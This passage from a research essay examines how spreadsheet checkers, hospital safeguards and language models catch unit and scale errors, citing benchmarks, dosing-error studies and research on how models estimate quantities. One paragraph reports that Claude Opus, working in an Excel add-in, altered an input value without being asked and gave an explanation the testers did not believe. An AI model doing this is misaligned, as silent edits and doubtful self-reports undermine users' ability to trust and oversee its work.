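The program labels cell B2 "homes" and "May". The formula B2+B3 adds homes in May to homes in June, which share the label "homes", so the program simplifies the sum to "homes, in May or June" and accepts it. It also accepts B2+C2, which is everything delivered in May. But B2+C3 adds homes in May to shops in June, which share no label and do not make a sensible total. The program flags that formula, probably rightly, since whoever wrote it likely selected the wrong row.

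Suppose the 400 is in cubic metres and the 90 is in litres. The program still accepts B2+C2, because no header mentions either measure. *Improving Feedback from Automated Reviews of Student Spreadsheets* (2023) describes a tool called XeLda, which comes closer to checking units in the ordinary sense. The user labels the cells that contain values, and XeLda calculates the unit each formula should produce, much as some programming languages do for variables. It then reports formulas that use units inconsistently. However, if the user labels both cells "litres", XeLda does not report the mismatch.

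The measured performance of automatic checkers varies widely. In Anderson's experiment, auditing programs caught only 27 per cent of the 14 planted errors. *ExceLint* (2019) reports a median precision and recall of 100 per cent for a program that looks for formulas breaking the pattern of the sheet's layout. Both results can be right, because a formula that adds eleven rows while its neighbours add twelve breaks the pattern, but a formula that is wrong in every column does not. Neither figure is much evidence of how well checkers find errors in typed-in numbers, because ExceLint looks for errors in formulas.

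### How do language models compare?

Language models can read labels and formulas together, and might also know what a sensible value would be. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a chip factory, with 12 seeded errors. The median model found nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and GPT-4o mini found two. The better models usually caught wrong formulas, but many models missed spelling mistakes and a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. They missed this tenfold input error even though the sheet seems to have made the correct price obvious. This is roughly the reverse of the human pattern, in which slips are the easiest errors to find.

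The same models did badly on four faulty formulas for classifying triangles. Thorne gave one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it, and the best score was three out of eight. These results come from one sheet and one set of formulas, with a single attempt each, on models from 2025 or earlier.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives newer models a harder test. It includes 100 debugging tasks on business workbooks averaging 21 sheets, in which the model must find and repair errors without being told what or where they are. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but produced a completely correct workbook in only 12 per cent of tasks, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One wrong cell fails the whole task, so the share of affected cells that a model repaired is a fairer measure of its ability. Opus 4.6 repaired 50 per cent overall.

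The benchmark also separately scores "unit mismatch" errors, in which a calculation combines incompatible units and so produces a figure of the wrong size. Opus 4.6 repaired 45 per cent of the affected cells, GPT-5.2 32 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 21 per cent. Opus 4.6 found wrong signs easier to fix, repairing 87 per cent of them. When Opus 4.6 failed a task, it had usually not inspected enough of the workbook or had chosen the wrong cells to change.

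Tracelight, a company that sells a spreadsheet-auditing tool, planted 480 errors in 80 large workbooks and asked systems only to find them. Claude Opus 4.8 found 37 per cent, GPT-5.5 found 31 per cent and the company's own tool found 68 per cent. Tracelight was testing its own product, so its results call for some caution, but the low scores for general models agree with *SpreadsheetBench 2*. The errors it lists are broken links, wrong references, flipped signs and numbers typed over formulas, and don't include correctly copied numbers with the wrong unit.

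A checker can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested models on financial statements, 62 with a detectable planted error and 43 without. In seven of the fourteen complete runs, the model called every statement wrong, so it caught every error but its verdicts were useless. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. That is impressive, but financial statements contain totals that have to agree with one another. *FinVerBench* reclassified three other planted errors as "not enough information" and left them out of the scoring because the fields needed to detect them were hidden. A checker looking for an inherited error often lacks the necessary information too.

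A model with permission to edit a spreadsheet can also corrupt its inputs. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), a test of Anthropic's Excel add-in, reports that Claude Opus changed a data value in a textbook problem without being asked. This affected the answer only in its sixth significant digit. When asked why, Claude said the change made the calculation more stable, but the testers did not believe it. Comparing the input cells before and after the model's edits would catch this kind of change without relying on the model's explanation.

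### What if the input cell is wrong?

The Cerrillos calculation would fit in three cells. The first holds the town's water use, 5,097,946.72, labelled "litres". The second multiplies 169 litres per second by the seconds in a year, and the third divides the second by the first. The labels agree, so XeLda would accept the sheet. Panko recommends typing figures in twice and comparing the entries to catch slips, but here the two entries would match. The error is not a mechanical, logic or omission error, since whoever built the sheet copied the source correctly, used the right formulas and left nothing out.

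Powell and colleagues had a category for wrong data, but they acknowledged that most spreadsheets do not document where their data came from and that "there is no practical way to check it". Even the person who built the sheet would have trouble checking it. The detection rates of 60 and 83 per cent are therefore weak evidence of how many inherited errors people would find, because a careful reader could find most of the planted errors from the sheet alone. The lesson about groups applies better to inherited errors, since three inspectors who all trust the label "litres" are no more likely to notice that it is wrong than one.

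Panko calls looking over results for reasonableness a "whiskey cure", after the popular but useless remedy for a cold, because people do it badly and then feel reassured. He is right about ordinary spreadsheet errors. Most of those that Powell and colleagues measured changed the result by less than 10 per cent, which is too little for a rough estimate to reveal. But a plausibility check such as dividing by the population exposes a thousandfold error in an input, which cell-by-cell inspection misses.

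Wrong inputs do serious harm. Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026, and 19 were data-entry errors, including extra zeros that led Kodak to overstate a severance cost by $11 million. Because these cases all reached the news, they don't show how common such errors are. Thorne and Collins recommend asking whether the units make sense and whether the result agrees with an independent source. In one of their cases, from 2026, California paid Sutter County roughly $105 million for education instead of $25 million because a row had shifted in the state's spreadsheet. The payment was only 4.2 times the correct amount, too small an error for most rough estimates to catch, but the county knew how much it was due and returned the extra $80 million.

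## What has medicine learned from tenfold and thousandfold dosing errors?

Hospital staff, like Sutter County, usually know or can look up roughly how large a figure should be, yet scale errors get past them too. A doctor works out a dose and writes or types it, a pharmacist reads the order and prepares the drug, and a nurse gives it, often through a pump the nurse has to program. Each of them copies the figure, and some convert it to another unit.

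In hospitals, a tenfold error is a dose that is ten times too large or too small. Its log error is 1 or −1, which makes it the smallest kind of scale error. Because such errors can kill, hospitals have counted and investigated them and set up many checks against them, and researchers have measured how well some of those checks work.

### How a dose goes wrong by a factor of ten

Many of these errors start with the way people write numbers. A doctor who writes "1.0 mg" risks a dose of 10 mg, because a decimal point can vanish on a fax or a carbon copy. Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) therefore advises doctors never to write a trailing zero after a decimal point, and to leave out decimals that make no difference. With most drugs, 72 mg works as well as 72.2 mg, but a nurse who misses the decimal point in 72.2 will give 722 mg.

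The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, publishes a list of notations that people misread. Most of the examples below come from ISMP (2024) and an older version of the list.

| Written | Misread as | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg | 10 mg | tenfold |
| 4U (four units) | 40 | tenfold |
| 100000 units | 10,000 or 1,000,000 units | tenfold, either way |
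| 10mg, with no space | 100 or 1,000, taking the "m" for one or two zeros | tenfold or a hundredfold |
| µg (microgram) | mg (milligram) | a thousandfold |
| Inderal40 mg | Inderal 140 mg | 3.5 times |

Other errors come from arithmetic, and these affect children much more because doctors usually calculate a child's dose from body weight. Timothy Lesar, a pharmacist at Albany Medical Center, reviewed 200 orders involving dose calculations at a teaching hospital. According to the University of Virginia (2015), he found 4.94 errors per 1,000 patient-days among children and 0.13 among adults. Misplaced decimal points accounted for 27.9 per cent of the children's errors. In another 16.3 per cent, the prescriber had not divided the day's total into separate doses.

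The weight can also be wrong. Medical Algorithms, a reference site that summarises Lesar's work, lists confusion between kilograms, grams, pounds and ounces as a source of error. Reading pounds as kilograms overstates a child's weight by a factor of 2.2, a log error of 0.34, which is too small to count as a scale error but large enough to matter with some drugs. Confusing grams with kilograms produces a thousandfold error. One physician recorded a newborn's weight as 720 kilograms, probably meaning 720 grams.

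Even a correct dose in milligrams has to be converted to a volume if the drug is a liquid, and that volume depends on the product's strength. If a pharmacy stocks two strengths in similar bottles, picking up the wrong one changes the dose even though the volume in the syringe matches the instructions. Typing errors can also occur when someone programs a pump. On many pumps the zero, the decimal point and the "enter" key are close together, and a sticking key can turn 8 into 88. A lawsuit in Michigan concerned a patient who was supposed to get 5.6 cc of an anaesthetic per minute but got 56.6. Drug Topics' *Tenfold errors can lead to tragedy* (2006) attributes this to a decimal error, but moving the decimal point would have given 56, so an extra keystroke seems at least as likely.

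### How many such errors are there?

The largest count comes from *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and McDonnell, 2012), which reviewed five years of voluntary staff reports at one children's hospital. Of 6,643 medication reports, 252 described a tenfold error, about one for every 1,600 patient days, and 22 of those described harm. Morphine was the drug most often involved, and the leading sources of error were wrong calculations and wrongly programmed pumps. Almost 30 per cent of the errors were underdoses, according to Patient Safety Solutions, and an underdose can also harm a child who needs the drug.

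*Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, by Yincent Tse and David Tuthill, covers the whole country. Every month for two years from July 2017, paediatricians and hospital pharmacists reported any error of tenfold or more in a child under 16. They reported 50 errors, or one for every 3,797 admissions, and 43 of these were overdoses. In 30 cases someone intervened before the child received the drug. Of the 20 children who received a wrong dose, five suffered temporary harm, including one who needed intensive care, and all recovered.

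The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* cites this study for a rate of 4.6 errors per 100,000 children a year and adds that almost a quarter of these errors cause moderate or severe harm. But the rate includes near misses. The five harmed children are a quarter of the 20 who received a wrong dose and only a tenth of all 50 cases, so the article seems to have applied a correct percentage to the wrong total.

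Both counts are minimums, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported. Lesar told Drug Topics that potential tenfold errors turned up once or twice a day at Albany, and that layers of review caught most of them. With all 631 beds full, one a day is about 0.16 per 100 patient-days, and empty beds would make the rate higher. Doherty and McDonnell's rate was only 0.062, even though they studied a children's hospital, where such errors should be more common.

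### A thousandfold overdose of zinc

In November 2006 a premature baby girl died at Summerlin Hospital Medical Center in Las Vegas after a pharmacist prepared an intravenous feed with a thousand times too much zinc. Newborns need tiny amounts of zinc, and hospitals add it to the liquid nutrition they give intravenously to babies who cannot yet feed. Drug Topics' *Infant death leads to changes at Las Vegas hospital* (2007) describes the case, drawing on testimony to the Nevada State Board of Pharmacy.

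The baby's doctor had ordered 330 micrograms of zinc, but the pharmacist who processed the order mistakenly selected milligrams. Two more pharmacists and several nurses missed the error. The first pharmacist told the board that the neonatal unit wrote its nutrition orders as an amount per volume of liquid in the bag, not per kilogram of the baby's weight. This helps explain why nobody noticed the error, though not why the pharmacist made it. Doctors know how much zinc a baby needs per kilogram, and anyone checking an order written per volume has to convert it before comparing it with that amount.

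The later checkers also had the right digits in front of them, since the figure was 330 in both the order and the preparation, and "mg" and "mcg" differ by one letter. Asking whether the amount was sensible would have exposed the error at once. A dosing table in the US Food and Drug Administration's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* of a zinc product recommends 400 micrograms per kilogram a day for a premature baby under 3 kilograms, and at most 3 milligrams a day for a child of any size. If the bag was a day's supply, 330 milligrams was 110 times that maximum. Three pharmacists had the training to recognise this and missed it, which suggests that knowing the right size of a figure helps little unless a step in the work makes people think about it.

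The board fined each pharmacist $2,500 and the hospital $10,000, the most it could. The hospital hired a paediatric pharmacist and changed its rules for nutrition orders.

A similar error nearly killed a two-year-old in 2019. According to MDLinx's *Top 10 medication errors and hazards, according to medication safety group*, a hospital's electronic form for children's nutrition measured zinc in milligrams, and the doctor could not change the unit. The doctor meant to order 700 micrograms but ordered 700 milligrams, and the ordering system gave no warning. A pharmacist at the outside company that mixed the feed thought the amount was large and called the hospital.

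The two cases needed different checks. In Las Vegas the order was correct, so carefully comparing the bag with the order (a faithfulness check) would have caught the error. In 2019 the order itself was wrong, so a technician who followed it exactly would have inherited the error, and every comparison with the order would have passed. The pharmacist caught it with a plausibility check.

### Safer notation and standard strengths

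The simplest safeguard is to ban notations that people misread. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a "Do Not Use" list that includes "U" for units, and ISMP recommends "mcg" in place of "µg". Such rules take little effort, but they only prevent misreading. The Las Vegas pharmacist selected the wrong unit and, as far as the testimony shows, had not misread a symbol.

Using one unit throughout removes the need to convert. Canadian makers of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, label it only in micrograms, but some doctors and pharmacists express doses in milligrams. ISMP Canada's *Express Levothyroxine Doses in Micrograms not Milligrams* (2017) describes multiple errors and near misses that occurred when people converted between the two units.

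Hospitals have also standardised the strength of drugs that they drip into a vein. Many used to mix a different strength for each child with the "rule of six", which puts 6 milligrams of drug per kilogram of body weight into 100 millilitres of fluid. The rule made the pump rate in millilitres an hour equal to the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute, so nurses could set the pump without further arithmetic. For a 3-kilogram baby, the mixture contains 18 milligrams of drug, or 180 micrograms per millilitre. A pump running at 1 millilitre an hour delivers 180 micrograms an hour, or 3 micrograms a minute, which is 1 microgram per kilogram per minute.

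When bags were mixed in proportion to a patient's weight, a 30-kilogram child's bag was ten times as strong as a 3-kilogram baby's, so swapping the two would cause a tenfold error. In the mid-2000s the Joint Commission made hospitals limit the number of strengths they used. Therapeutic Research Center's *Med Error Prevention in Neonates* lists among the reasons fewer errors when a sick baby moves between hospitals and when staff program pumps. A pump can also store a few standard strengths and check the dose.

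There is some measured evidence that taking arithmetic away from people reduces errors. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, a systematic review, includes a study in which an online calculator for children's infusions cut the share of orders with at least one error from 55 to 6 per cent, and high-risk errors from 26 per cent to none. In another study, a standard order form in a paediatric resuscitation room cut prescribing errors from 15 to 6 per cent. The review grades the evidence as low in quality for the calculator and moderate for the form, but it would take a large bias to explain all of the fall from 55 to 6 per cent.

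Standardising also carries a risk, because everyone who uses a standard inherits any error in it. ISMP Canada's *Drug Shortages Highlight the Need for Independent Double Checks* (2013) reports that a shortage in 2013 led a Canadian healthcare organisation to switch to a zinc product of a different strength and revise its master formula for newborns' nutrition. Staff made calculation errors in the revision, and several babies received more trace elements than their doctors intended. Checking each bag against the formula could not have caught the errors, because they were in the formula itself.

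### Limits that warn and limits that block

Software can compare each dose with a range. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes two responses to a dose outside that range. A soft stop shows a warning that the user can dismiss. A hard stop prevents the user from continuing, at least until they have done something substantial, such as consulting a pharmacist. Modern infusion pumps can do both, using a drug library, a stored table of limits for each drug.

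*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports on their use from 2014 to 2016. Nurses exceeded an upper soft limit 10,168 times and overrode the warning 8,075 times (79 per cent). They cancelled or reprogrammed the other 2,093 infusions. They also tried to exceed an upper hard limit 160 times, and none of those infusions went ahead. Some attempts were at more than 20 times the hard limit. The researchers reviewed 20 of the hard stops and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing, which requires a high rate but delivers nothing to the baby.

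The 8,075 alerts that nurses overrode, 79 per cent of the total, were not necessarily all errors. Doctors often have good reasons to go slightly above a usual maximum, and the soft limits were there to make people look again. Problems arise when nearly every warning is a false alarm. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals* reports that software produced 4.4 million alerts of all kinds for 5.1 million prescribed medications, and that clinicians overrode 95 per cent of the alerts. On the wards there were 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered, probably too many for anyone to consider each one properly.

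*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* examined 382 alerts and found only 28 clinically relevant, a precision of 7.3 per cent. A doctor who read every one of those alerts would have read about 14 for each relevant one. The reviewers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the precision of all the system's alerts was probably higher.

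Removing unimportant alerts appears to help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 drug interaction warnings at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where staff had screened out trivial warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68 per cent appropriate. Interaction warnings differ from dose warnings, and the Saudi hospitals differ from American clinics in many ways, so the gap between 5 and 40 per cent cannot all be due to screening.

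The pump results suggest setting hard limits that correct orders would almost never cross. A limit of 30 milligrams of zinc a day, ten times the highest dose in the FDA's table, would stop both zinc orders and hardly ever delay a correct one. Soft limits can handle doses that are unusual but possible, because some patients need more than the table recommends.

A dose limit works only if someone has entered it, and the ordering system in the 2019 case either had no limit for zinc or failed to apply one. Limits per kilogram also depend on the recorded weight. If someone enters a baby's weight in grams as kilograms, the dose and the limit both rise a thousandfold, and the system accepts the overdose. Two errors in the Italian water survey, each a factor of a thousand, cancelled in a ratio in much the same way. Duke University Hospital's dosing software therefore checks for wrong or outdated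 weights, as Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011) describe in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*.

### Does a second person help?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only limited evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies and rated three of them good. One of the three linked double checking to significantly fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

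In one of the good studies, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient with planted errors, some using a drug that required a double check and others using one that did not. Even with the double check, only a third of the nurses caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent in the other group. All of the double-check group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the other group. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in catching the wrong dose, and the two groups used different drugs. Nurses could recognise the wrong drug from its label, but to check the dose they had to calculate it from the patient's weight.

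Nurses also tend to skip checking the dose calculation, the step most likely to reveal a tenfold error. Koyama and colleagues cite an observational study of 2,000 doses in a children's hospital, where two nurses did most steps of the double-check at least 90 per cent of the time but checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* disputes the review's conclusion, arguing that all seven studies that tested the effect of double checking on errors found fewer errors with it. This is an overstatement, because one of the seven was too small to support either side. In that study, which covered 12 rural hospitals, double checks stopped one of ten errors before it reached the patient, and single checks stopped seven of 23. ISMP's better argument is that most of the studies did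 not record whether the second check was independent.

A check is independent if the second person works out the answer without knowing the first person's. In a primed check, the first nurse says, for example, "this is 5 milligrams, can you check it?", and the second looks for a 5 and finds one. In an independent check, the second nurse takes the order, the child's weight and the product's strength, calculates the volume alone, and only then looks at the syringe. The nurse calculates first for the same reason that one makes a Fermi estimate before seeing the reported figure.

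Nurses rarely double-check doses independently of each other. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0 per cent) and a primed one for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). The required checks had no significant association with errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

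The study is good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether those work better. The odds of an error were also 29 per cent lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. These nurses may have checked more attentively because they had a reason to, or they may have been more careful anyway.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of double checking, ten of which examined what affects whether nurses do it. Nurses skipped checks for reasons including interruptions, a heavy workload, having no second nurse available and thinking the risk was low. ISMP advises hospitals to prioritize barriers such as hard stops, and to reserve independent checks for the few most dangerous drugs and tasks so that staff have time to do them properly. *Medical error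 in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to contradict this advice, but its results may not reflect the effect of the checks. Units that had a second nurse check the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. Yet units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks were responsible for the difference. Units with more errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or units with selective checks may simply report more of their errors.

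Even two independent checkers would both get the wrong answer if they worked from the faulty Canadian formula. The second checker needs to calculate the answer another way, such as from the recommended amount per kilogram.

### Why a dose is easier to check than most figures

Most drugs have a published dose range that an order can be checked against. In the 2019 case, the FDA's table gives 50 micrograms of zinc per kilogram for a child of 10 kilograms or more. At that rate, the intended 700 micrograms is the dose for a child of 14 kilograms, a plausible weight for a two-year-old, while the 700 milligrams on the order corresponds to a weight of 14 tonnes. The pharmacist needed to know little about the child to see that something was wrong, and software could have made the same comparison.

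The range has to be per kilogram because children's weights vary so much. At 1 milligram per kilogram, a newborn of 3 kilograms needs 3 milligrams and a child of 30 kilograms needs 30, so the correct dose for the child would be a tenfold overdose for the newborn. According to a source in The Pharmaceutical Journal, adults have one usual dose of paracetamol, but "that doesn't work in paediatrics". A tenfold gap between the written dose and the expected one is therefore strong evidence of a slip when the checker has the child's weight and a published range, but weak evidence when the checker knows only the drug and has to guess the dose.

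Most figures that people cite have no published table of minimum and maximum values. A person or research assistant checking a town's water use, a data centre's share of it or the cost of a government programme has to work out a range first. For Cerrillos, Masley could start from how much water a person uses. For something new or unusual, the checker may have no familiar quantity to start from, and the range may then be too wide to reveal even a thousandfold error.

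## Do language models understand units and sizes well enough to check a figure?

A research assistant without a published range has to work one out, as Masley did for Cerrillos. This can involve estimating quantities, converting units, tracking units through a calculation and comparing the result with the printed figure. Researchers have tested these skills separately, mostly on small models that anyone can download and run. Those models are good at telling very different quantities apart and usually good at converting units, but their estimates are often off by a factor of more than a hundred.

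### Comparing two quantities

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that language models seem to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m using rules of thumb about the numbers and the units, rather than converting both to the same unit. They asked seven open models to name the larger of two lengths or masses immediately, without written reasoning. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

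To measure how close each comparison was, they used the *quantity margin*, the logarithm of the first quantity divided by the second. It is the sum of a part from the numerals, *r*, and a part from the sizes of the units, *s*:

$$\text{quantity margin} = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the numerals contribute log(110/1.2), or 1.96, and the units contribute −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The margin is therefore −0.04, which is negative because 1.2 m is longer and close to zero because the two lengths are similar.

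The models were accurate when the margin between the two quantities was large and much less so when it was near zero. Errors clustered where the larger numeral pointed to one answer and the larger unit pointed about as strongly to the other. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths with margins within 0.2 of zero, the margin explained only 2 per cent of the variation, while which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76 per cent. Altering the internal activity that carried these two cues also changed the model's answers more effectively than altering the activity that carried the converted sizes. Given 110 centimetres and 1.2 metres, the model seems to weigh the larger numeral against the larger unit without first converting either length.

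This shortcut does little harm when the error is a factor of a thousand, which moves the margin by 3. The models struggled most when the margin was within 0.2 of zero, meaning the two quantities differed by a factor of about 1.6 or less. Masley's second comparison, for example, set 5.1 million "litres" against roughly 5.4 million cubic metres. The numerals contribute −0.02 and the units −3, so the margin is −3.02 and the comparison should be easy. Sasaki and colleagues supplied both quantities in the question, but a checker usually has only the printed figure and must find the other quantity itself.

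### Converting between units

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested whether models solve a word problem equally well when its quantities appear in a smaller unit, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres. The question still asked for the answer in the larger unit. On 1,000 such problems, three versions of Qwen3.5 got 99.7 to 99.9 per cent right and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1 per cent. Mistral Small 4 got 69.9 per cent, although it had solved 98 per cent of the same problems in their original units.

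Of Mistral's 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of ten, 70 by a hundred and 99 by a thousand. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres.

Mistral had given a number in one unit but labelled it with the unit the question asked for, much as happened with the Cerrillos figures. Rescaling would catch this error too, because if 11 boards have a total length of 3,630 metres, each is 330 metres long, which is too long for a board.

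Nearly all the power-of-ten errors (253 of 265) came from two of the four types of problem, so the 69.9 per cent depends heavily on the mix of problems. Mistral got 98 per cent right when adding volumes but only 44 per cent when multiplying a length by a number of pieces. Its answers were also short, with a median of 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models. Writing out the conversion might have prevented many of the errors, though Atta-Duncan did not test this.

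Models can also make mistakes when converting between ways of counting. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering questions from supplied documents, reports that models often wrote "760 million yen" when the correct amount was 7.6 billion. Japanese has a word for 100 million, and 7.6 billion is 76 of those, so it is easy to lose a factor of ten when translating the amount into English.

One way to look for such errors is to pose the same problem in different units and see whether the answers disagree. Atta-Duncan tried a version of this method on 120 problems, writing the quantities as decimals, fractions or percentages or in other units. Whenever a model's three answers agreed, they were right. But of the 122 times they disagreed, 121 were false alarms, because the method's final answer was still correct. Rewording the problems without changing the numbers produced only 15 disagreements.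 The models made hardly any errors on these problems, so the experiment shows little about how many errors the method would catch, but it does show that the method can waste a lot of a checker's time.

Unit errors make up a small share of models' mistakes on general tests. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures across many benchmarks, reports a 1.82 per cent prevalence of unit conversion errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, found that unit errors were under 2 per cent of mistakes on graduate physics problems, where models much more often applied the wrong concept. These low shares are only mildly reassuring, because a model that fails most of a physics exam for other reasons will have a low share of unit errors even if it handles units poorly. A single thousandfold error can also do more damage than many small ones.

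### Keeping track of units through a calculation

Checking a figure often takes several steps, and the unit can change at any of them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a worked solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In some solutions, the researchers changed the unit partway through. One problem asked how many minutes it would take to wash 64 windows, and the altered solution gave the time as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. Each model completed 100 problems, with and without the change.

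| Model | Original unit | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| Average of all 13 models | 94.8% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 to the window problem, although the question asked for minutes. The paper marks only the drops for GPT-4o mini and Ministral 3B as statistically significant, so the eight-point drop for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence.

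This experiment measured whether models keep track of units. It provides little evidence about whether they detect errors, because 9,600 seconds and 160 minutes are the same length of time, so there was no error to detect. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. Many questions ask only "how long" something takes, so a correct answer in seconds can be marked wrong because the expected answer is a number of minutes.

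One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers illustrates why tracking units and finding errors are different skills. The altered solution correctly gave three hours as 10,800 seconds, although the line was badly written because it multiplied three hours by "60 minutes". Sonnet wrote that the solution had "incorrectly stated" the time, recalculated it as 180 minutes and got the right final answer. This counts as a success on the test, but it would be a false alarm in a review of a report's figures.

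Aravindan and Kejriwal also inserted false arithmetic, such as 9 × 4 = 15, into other solutions. This hurt small models far more than a changed unit did, but resistance to false arithmetic rose with model size about three times as steeply as resistance to changed units. The comparison is rough, because the sizes of the closed models are guesses and small models had less room to improve on the unit problems. Still, a larger model's skill at arithmetic does not guarantee that it will follow a change of unit.

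Professional calculations are harder still. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on the heating and airflow calculations that engineers use to design heat shields for very fast aircraft and spacecraft. GPT-5.2 gave the right unit in 87.6 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 85 per cent. About 5 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers were missing, which lowered its score. Both models got the number right less often than the unit. GPT-5.2 came within 10 per cent of the correct value on 81 per cent of problems, and Opus 4.5 on 66 per cent.

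Another model also graded each solution from 0 to 2 on several qualities. GPT-5.2 scored 1.89 for consistent units and 1.79 for physically reasonable values, and Opus 4.5 scored 1.80 and 1.59. Human graders were slightly stricter about whether values were reasonable. These results suggest that models can handle units consistently and still produce figures of an implausible size. The results need some caution because the paper's model counts are inconsistent, with 13 tested, six excluded and 12 ranked.

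### How close are models' own estimates?

The strongest evidence that models are weak here comes from Fermi estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from the realFP dataset, using 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

An answer counted as right to the order of magnitude if its log error was at most 0.5, a factor of about three either way. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 per cent of answers met this standard, and 30 to 63 per cent were off by more than a hundredfold. The median error across all models was 1.86 powers of ten, a factor of about 70. The German speakers who estimated country populations typically had a median error of 0.36 powers of ten, but their questions were much more familiar. A checker whose estimates are usually off by a factor of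 70 has almost no chance of recognising even a thousandfold error.

The experiment's design probably made the models look worse than they would in use. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the models' extended reasoning modes and limited the length of the answers. Their original prompt also asked for the final number before the explanation, so the explanation could not improve the number. A revised prompt reduced the average error by 0.20 powers of ten in the models tested with both prompts. Some questions also had true answers far more extreme than most published figures, ranging from 10<sup>−29</sup> to 10<sup>90</sup>.

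Better arithmetic does not seem to fix these errors. In one experiment, when the models listed the quantities to multiply and a program did the multiplication, the share of answers off by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. The models had chosen the wrong quantities, and multiplying several bad guesses exactly can give a worse answer than one rough guess at the total. Zheng and colleagues found that a calculator raised GPT-5.2's overall score by only about two points out of 100 and did not help it choose the right formula.

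No one seems to have published a Fermi test of the frontier models of 2026. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. The researchers asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The median error was 16 to 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, about 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 37 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.2, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but did not consistently help across the models.

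An error of 23 per cent is a log error of about 0.1. If a model could estimate a town's water use that well, even a tenfold error would stand out. But many of the answers were percentages, which leave little room for a thousandfold error, and a median does not show how far off the worst guesses were. The models were also weaker on specialised health data than on commonly discussed topics. Newer models probably estimate familiar quantities far better than the small models did on realFP, but these results do not show how well they would estimate unfamiliar ones.

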